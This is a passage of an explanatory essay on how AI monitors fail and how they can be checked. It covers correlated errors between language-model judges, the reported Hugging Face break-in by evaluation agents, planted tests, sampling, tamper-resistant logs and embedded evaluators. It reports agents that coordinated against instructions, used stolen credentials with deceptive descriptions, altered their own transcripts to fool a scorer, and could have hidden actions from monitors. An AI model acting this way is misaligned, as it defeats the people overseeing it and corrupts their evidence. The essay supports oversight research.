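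These estimates already assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks one slightly stronger than itself. If that model passes, it checks the next, and so on up to a far stronger model. Each gap is smaller than it would be if the first model supervised the last directly, but every step has to succeed. Ten steps that each work 95% of the time will all succeed only about 60% of the time. Engels and colleagues found that extra steps help in games that favour the overseer, but that a single step is usually best in games that favour the other side.

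The table shows projections from the fitted curves, and some actual matches went better for the overseers. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers rarely won much more than half their matches against the weakest checkers. More capable attackers won more often mainly because their sabotaged programs worked, and their hidden flaws were no harder to spot. In debate, more capable judges did better on three of the four sets of questions, while more capable debaters gained little advantage, as one would expect when both sides improve together.

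The games are also much simpler than real oversight. The researchers told the models to misbehave, the hidden flaws were often obvious to people, and an AI that role-plays an escape in a story may be unable to carry out its plan. So a company can't use the exact percentages to predict how well its monitor would do. But the results suggest that the size of the gap matters a great deal and that its effect depends on the task.

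*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) shows how a weak overseer can limit a stronger agent's failures if it gets good feedback. The agent had instructions to plant security holes in code, and weaker overseers held it to a 9.7% failure rate, close to the 10% the researchers had chosen. But the method's guarantee assumes that somebody finds out after each step whether it did harm, which is often what a monitor is there to discover.

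### Two checks that fail together

If one monitor misses 10% of bad actions, adding another that also misses 10% seems to reduce the misses to 1%. This is true only if the two fail independently. In general, if each check misses a share *m* of bad actions and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then the share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

When *m* is 10%, this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. The correlation ρ is 0 if a miss by one check doesn't change the other's chance of missing, and 1 if they always miss the same actions.

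| Correlation | Share missed by both | Missed out of 1,000 bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 91 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

If two checks each catch 90% of bad actions and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second check catches only 45% of the bad actions that the first one missed. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the number that get past both, compared with independent checks.

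Adding more checks may not help much either. Suppose 5% of bad actions look harmless to every model of a certain kind, and each monitor misses about 5.3% of the rest at random. Each monitor then misses 10% overall, and two together miss about 5.3%. Ten monitors still miss 5%, because those actions look harmless to all of them. If the ten monitors were independent and each missed 10%, they would all miss the same bad action only once in ten billion.

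The same formula applies to an agent and its monitor. If each would misjudge 10% of situations and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the agent will make a mistake that the monitor misses in 5.5% of situations.

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write separate programs from the same specification, and the system runs them all and accepts the majority answer. If three programs fail independently, each once in 1,000 runs, at least two of them will fail together only about three times in a million runs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs do fail independently.

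Knight and Leveson collected 27 programs that people at two universities had written from one specification. Ganssle, who edits an engineering newsletter, reports that each program went through a million automated tests. The programs were extremely reliable individually, but *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level. The programmers had not copied each other, so a likely explanation is that some cases are hard for everyone.

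Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing it. The experiment shows that keeping the writers apart is not enough to justify multiplying their programs' failure rates together. But one experiment with one specification can't show how strongly program failures are correlated in general, and it doesn't show that voting is useless.

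The better two monitors are, the harder it is to measure directly how often they fail together, and for very good monitors it is not possible. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where software must be extremely reliable. If two monitors each missed one bad action in 1,000, independence would predict one joint miss in a million. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, a tester would need about three million known bad actions with no joint misses, whereas METR's MALT collection has 103 examples of genuine cheating.

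The main objection to N-version programming used to be cost, because three programs cost about three times as much as one. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that cheap programs from language models have led people to try the idea again. A company can now get 27 versions of a program, or 27 monitors, in an afternoon. But if they all come from related models, they may be more like 27 copies of one program than like Knight and Leveson's 27 programs.

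### Models that make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models give the same wrong answer. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Picking wrong answers at random would have given 33% and 13%.

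Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed on more of their errors. But using a monitor from a different company does not guarantee independence. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

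Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. The agreement is still a problem whatever its cause, because a monitor that accepts the same bad arguments as the agent won't flag them.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This overrated models less accurate than the marker, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the marker had made the same mistake. The inflation was often especially large for models from the marker's own company. More accurate models were underrated, because their right answers were marked wrong on questions the marker had got wrong. So a weak monitor can raise false alarms about a stronger agent's good work as well as miss its errors.

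Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges on written answers to 8,707 questions. One judge, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the researchers had the right answers, the order was reversed, with the small Qwen model scoring 41% and the Llama model 51%.

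Accurate models often agree by chance, so Goel and colleagues had to correct for this to compare models fairly. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. Goel and colleagues built on an existing measure that works like Fleiss' kappa, the statistic for agreement between reviewers. It divides the models' agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, the result is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. This is the same as the example of two checks that each miss 10% and have a correlation of 0.5. Goel and colleagues' own measure also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

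All nine judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Accuracy explained part of this, because models similar to a good judge tend to be good too. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Across 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers.

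Both studies used models that are now well out of date, and neither measured how well models detect misconduct in an agent's transcript. Goel and colleagues also point out that they found only a correlation between similarity and favourable marking. To show that similarity causes the favourable marking, someone would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

Newer evidence, though from a narrow field, suggests that the problem persists. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

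Yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which suggests a better use for a panel than taking a vote. If a company sends a case to a person whenever any model disagrees, it will catch most of the errors that a vote would miss. It will also get many more false alarms, because a weak model will often disagree with a right answer and nearly all cases in everyday monitoring are harmless.

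### AI auditing AI after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation in which tens of thousands of agents were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to take part in a break-in at Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an account of what the agents did and why, by two members of METR's staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

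In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) says the roughly 1,300 transcripts were as long as about 10,000 novels, so each investigator would have had to read more than 500 novels a day. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, and OpenAI paid the computing bill of about $400,000. These analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents under investigation also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the others ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model.

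METR found that its analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change, with a description that made the change look innocent. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the first account might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent under review had approval from "the board", which was the message board where the agents were planning the break-in.

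A second opinion from an independent reader should have made the mistake less likely to go uncorrected. Here, the second reader made a larger error in the same direction as the first, an example of correlated failure.

The analysis agents also made more obvious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. An early search for deception missed that some agents had altered the records of their own actions. A later search for altered records found them in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, but still missed some. METR thinks this was mostly because the activity was too complex for GPT-5.6 Sol to follow. The auditor was therefore too weak for some of the work, and its close relation to the agents it was checking also raised doubts about its independence.

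The alterations METR found were all small, obvious tests. But they matter for any system with two monitors, because otherwise independent monitors will make the same mistake if they rely on the same false record.

The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the analysis agents produced more than a thousand pages of reports, which were often hard to understand and did not always highlight what mattered. METR did not notice any analysis agents lying, but was not confident that it would have detected a lie. It also worried that reading about agents working together against instructions might encourage the analysis agents to do the same.

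Some findings depend much less on the auditor's viewpoint. To estimate whether their set of transcripts was complete, the investigators had an analysis agent search for the senders of 100 randomly chosen messages. For 93 of them, it found the exact action that sent the message. Anyone can confirm such a match by looking at the transcript, so any bias the searcher has toward the sender matters little. Whether an agent meant to deceive people is harder to check, and METR's finding that agents rarely seemed to be trying to do so rests heavily on what GPT-5.6 Sol reported.

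Albergotti concludes that using AI to investigate AI "came up short". METR, in a more balanced assessment, says that people with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but that a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available. Its investigators are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can examine by hand.

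The case does not prove that the auditor gave charitable accounts because it came from the same family as its subject. Language models may tend to adopt the viewpoint of any long text they read, whoever wrote it, and METR does not report giving the same transcripts to another company's model for comparison. Hall and Thompson say they have begun to study whether a model can faithfully audit another from the same company. Until there is a direct comparison, the safest reading is that an auditor from the same family could share its subject's faults, and that at least one such auditor made the errors one would expect if it did.

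### Trading some ability for different faults

A weaker monitor can be the better choice if its faults are different enough. Suppose a company stops an action whenever any monitor flags it, and already has a monitor that misses 10% of bad actions.

| Second monitor | Misses alone | Correlation with the first | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong but closely related | 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| Weaker but independent | 30% | 0 | 3% |
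| Much weaker but independent | 55% | 0 | 5.5% |

A second monitor that is independent of the first and catches only 45% of bad actions adds as much as one that is closely related to the first and catches 90%. A company that chooses its second monitor by catch rate alone could therefore choose the one that adds less.

Independent monitors, however, raise more false alarms between them than correlated ones do. If each monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions, two independent ones will together flag 9.75% of them. Two whose false alarms have a correlation of 0.5 will flag about 7.4%, because more of their false alarms fall on the same actions. A weak monitor probably also raises more false alarms than a strong one, so the company may need another stage to clear them.

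Some evidence from training suggests that it is useful for models to make different mistakes. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller, weaker ones that had already learned the task. Training raised the larger models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their teachers' 79.2%. The gains were largest on tasks where teacher and student had made different mistakes. This shows that a weaker model can have knowledge that a stronger one lacks, but not that it would catch a stronger model trying to deceive it.

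Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so the most independent second check may not be a language model. A program that compares the number of orders a router sends with the number it received is unaffected by the router's reasoning. A probe reads an agent's activations instead of its words, so a misleading explanation is less likely to fool it. Such checks cover fewer kinds of misconduct, so they work better alongside a capable monitor than in place of one. They can still share a fault with that monitor, for example if the same people chose the test cases for both.

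A company can measure how well two monitors complement each other by running both on the same transcripts known to contain misconduct and counting the ones that both miss. If each monitor misses 10% of 1,000 such transcripts, both should miss about ten if their errors are independent and about 55 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a difference large enough to detect easily. But a low count is evidence only about the kinds of misconduct in the test, and two monitors that fail on different known cases may still both miss a kind that nobody has thought to test.

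## Who checks the monitors?

People who need a monitor to know whether an agent is behaving well also need a way to know whether the monitor is working. A second monitor could check the first, but it would have its own faults and would seem to need a third. Language models have many faults in common, so a longer chain of them may cost more to run without being much more reliable. At some point people have to check a machine without relying on another one.

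In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, the Etzionis argue that the people who build and use AI systems are responsible for them, and should therefore have ultimate authority over the guardians too. R Street Institute's *Experts* quotes Etzioni calling an easily found off switch "the best we can hope for".

But an off switch only helps if somebody knows when to use it. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face weeks earlier than they did. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May, and a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on call traced the alert to the evaluation and the message board, but misjudged what they were seeing and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

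OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity when its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, unless staff can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company eventually wants severe alerts to shut systems down automatically. That would remove the human delay, but it would also make it more important to know whether the monitor works, because its alerts alone would trigger a shutdown.

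Switching off a faulty monitor can also make things worse, because the agents it was watching may keep running unwatched. A safer design stops the agents whenever the monitor stops responding, as a train's air brakes engage when their supply pipe loses pressure.

### Where the chain can end

A better reply to the regress is that people can check a monitor without repeating its work. An inspector can test a shop's scales with a known weight instead of reweighing everything the shop has sold. The effort depends on how many tests the inspector runs, not on how many customers the shop has. In the same way, people can test a monitor on a few hundred cases even if it reads a million actions a day.

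A language-model monitor is far more complicated than a set of scales or the Etzionis' circuit breaker, but the part that people have to inspect closely can be small. For example, an ordinary program could send every proposed action to the monitor, block any action the monitor hasn't approved, and record the result. Engineers can read that program line by line, then treat the monitor as a black box and measure how often it is right.

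This only works if every action goes through the program. People also have to be able to judge the test results for themselves. If another model marks the test, somebody has to check that model too. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues warn in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that the tools evaluators use to inspect agents "themselves require evaluation". People have to repeat the tests whenever the company changes the monitor or the agent, because a monitor that could follow last year's agent may be unable to follow a newer one.

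### Whether the monitor was running

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had been monitoring the chain of thought in many of its largest training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents. But these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", so their accuracy made no difference in July.

A company can monitor nearly all of one kind of work and none of another. Suppose a monitor runs on 99% of a company's agent activity and catches 90% of the bad actions there. If half of all bad actions happen in the other 1%, the monitor catches only 45% of them. This is a realistic worry because the work companies leave unmonitored may be unusually dangerous. OpenAI was running these evaluations with reduced safeguards to find out how much damage the models could do.

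The company now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, it requires monitoring for every use with tools.

Agents may also find gaps that their developers don't know about. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors.

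People can do much of this checking without AI. If the computers that run the agents count 1,000,000 actions and the monitor has received records of 990,000, somebody needs to find the other 10,000. Knight Capital had no similar check comparing the orders entering its router with those leaving it. The count has to come from a system the agents cannot alter and include every computer they run on.

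### Planted tests

Companies test a monitor's accuracy by giving it cases whose answers they already know. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, describes how Anthropic and OpenAI do this. The companies create transcripts of an agent doing something harmful, which GovAI calls synthetic attacks, and check whether the monitor flags them.

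The great advantage of planted tests is that nobody has to wait for real attacks, which may be very rare. But a flag is only the start of the process. Further filters may discard it before any person sees it, and a person who does see it may decide that it is harmless. The share of attacks that the company acts on is therefore roughly

$$\text{share monitored} \times \text{share sent to a person} \times \text{share the person escalates}$$

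If a company monitors 90% of its agents' work, sends 80% of the attacks in that work to human reviewers, and the reviewers escalate 75% of those, it acts on 54% of attacks. Publishing only one of the first three figures would make the system look much better than it is.

GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge from what Anthropic and OpenAI publish how well either company's offline monitoring works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those flags pass the later filters. OpenAI compares its monitoring with employees' reports, which leave out anything that employees didn't notice. As far as GovAI knows, no other AI company has published anything about its offline monitoring.

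GovAI makes five recommendations to companies:

1. Report what fraction of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment.
2. Report what fraction of synthetic attacks the system sends to human review.
3. Report what fraction of those the reviewers escalate.
4. Report how long it takes to detect an attack.
5. Make the synthetic attacks resemble the attacks that a real misaligned model might attempt.

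The first three supply the figures in the formula, and the fourth matters because a perfect catch rate is little use if the damage is done before anyone reads the alert. The fifth is the hardest to meet. OpenAI can copy the attacks it recorded in July, but it warns that future incidents may look different. A company can also invent new attacks for its tests, but only of the kinds it has thought of.

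OpenAI warns that test environments which seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. Its warning is about testing agents, but a monitor built on a newer model might also recognise a planted transcript and treat it differently from ordinary work.

Developers can test a monitor harder by having capable agents look for ways around it. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by advanced agents to evade or disable them. These attempts could reveal weaknesses that OpenAI's staff had not imagined, though an agent that was working against the company might not try its hardest in such a test.

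### Reviewing a random sample

Planted tests measure how well a monitor catches known kinds of attack. People can look for problems nobody anticipated by reviewing a random sample of the real actions the monitor let through.

Suppose a share *p* of those actions is bad. The chance that a random sample of *n* contains none of them is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a fraction *p* of the actions a monitor lets through are bad, the chance that reviewers find none in a random sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If reviewers find nothing wrong in a sample of 300, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the actions the monitor let through are bad.

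| Reviews that find nothing wrong | Upper limit on the share of bad actions | Reviewing time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 2,500 hours |

The sample size needed hardly depends on how many actions the agents take. A company whose agents take a million actions a day doesn't need a larger sample than one whose agents take 50,000. So a few people can use sampling to check a monitor for common faults, no matter how fast the volume of work grows.

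Sampling is much less useful for rare faults. A limit of 1% still allows almost 10,000 bad actions in a million. In the earlier example, the monitor missed 20 bad actions, or about one in every 47,500 that it let through. A reviewer who spent more than a year of full-time work reading 30,000 of those would still have a 53% chance of finding none of the 20. If any one of them could be catastrophic, the company needs another protection against it. The company can also sample more heavily where mistakes do the most harm, for example by taking all 300 reviews from actions that nobody can undo.

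The rule also works only if reviewers recognise every bad action they read. If they notice only half, a clean sample of 300 supports a limit of 2%, not 1%. Anthropic's paid testers rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw, and at that rate the limit would be about 7%. Reviewers with time to study each case should do better than testers who were trying to finish a coding task, but a company can check this only by planting bad actions in the sample.

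An agent that goes wrong may take hundreds of bad actions in a row, so a sample of 300 actions from three agents is much weaker evidence than a sample of 300 actions from 300 agents.

### Records that agents cannot change

All these checks depend on accurate records. METR explains that the agents that altered their transcripts in July were trying to fool the program that scored the evaluation, because they wrongly believed it would read the transcripts to see how they had got their answers. The changes also damaged evidence that human investigators would later use, whether or not the agents had those investigators in mind.

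A common way to make a record tamper-resistant is to link its entries. A program computes a short code, called a hash, from each entry *x* together with the previous entry's hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, x_i)$$

Here *H* is a public formula for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same hash. If somebody changes entry 500 of 1,000, its hash and every later hash change. Anyone who kept a copy of the original final hash can recompute the chain and see that the two no longer match. An ordinary computer can do this quickly, and the check requires no judgement.

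However, linking the entries protects a record only after a program has written it. If an agent makes the record show one command while the computer runs another, the chain will preserve the false entry. The record should therefore come from the system that carries out the command, outside the agent's control. A company can also keep two records in different places, such as the agent's transcript and a log of network traffic, and compare them.

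Records must also be complete, because a sample cannot include activity that nobody recorded. The transcripts and messages that OpenAI gave METR left out a small part of the agents' activity.

### Outside evaluators

A company that tests its own monitor has reasons to choose easy tests and publish favorable results. Caleb Watney, then at the R Street Institute, a US think tank, proposed making the guardians' inputs and functions public so that, in some sense, "everyone watches the watcher". But agents could read these details too, and Astra's reasoning revealed less when it had information about its monitor. Publishing test results, as GovAI recommends, reveals much less about the monitor, but the public then has to trust whoever ran the tests.

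Outside evaluators could run the monitors or check how the company ran them. Until recently, these evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. Testing the finished model would not show whether they do.

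In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let "embedded" evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that these evaluators examine at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, and the models' alignment. It also recommends that they work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns.

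monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, set out what evaluators should test in Apollo Research's view. They propose six claims that a developer should be able to support about its monitors, beginning with these three:

- **Coverage:** monitors run everywhere that the company uses its models internally.
- **Capability:** if a rogue internal deployment occurred, the monitors would detect it.
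- **Trust:** the monitors themselves are trusted.

The proposal covers whether a company would notice an agent subverting a monitor and disclose it properly, but not sandboxes and other measures that limit the damage. The order of the claims makes sense, because OpenAI's monitors failed on coverage in July before anyone could find out how capable they were. The claim about trust turns the question of who checks the monitors into something evaluators can try to disprove. This claim is difficult to establish because developers often build monitors from their own internal models. Apollo Research sells a monitor and carries out evaluations, so it would benefit if companies adopted its proposal, but that doesn't make the claims less sensible.

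### How much outsiders can see

METR has had more access than most evaluators. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR now wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

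METR's investigation at OpenAI fell well short of that. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could examine and at first planned for only two days on site. It could remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and it stands by its conclusions. But even an unpaid evaluator is under some pressure if a company can decline to invite it back. METR admits that, while drafting the report and agreeing redactions, it was conscious that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again.

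The evaluators who reviewed OpenAI's monitoring that summer were more restricted in what they could publish. METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report and the public a broad summary. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary. CNA reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The review still improved the monitoring, because it found weaknesses that OpenAI had evidently missed, but it did much less to help outsiders judge the result.

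In November, OpenAI announced four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

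Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by thezvi that reproduces many of the terms, reports that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any removals affect its conclusions, which is better than the terms of the summer review. But it cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

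None of this is yet a full check on OpenAI's monitors. Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion. METR will start by examining misbehaviour in one large training run, including failures the monitors may have missed. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of the monitors but have not decided what it will cover.

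Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic will pay directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own funding.

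These arrangements are voluntary, so each company can decide whom to admit, for how long and on what terms. Illinois is due to start requiring audits in 2028. A legal requirement can stop a company from cancelling an audit that is going badly, but an auditor will learn little about a monitor without the right to choose the test cases, see the records and publish the miss rate.
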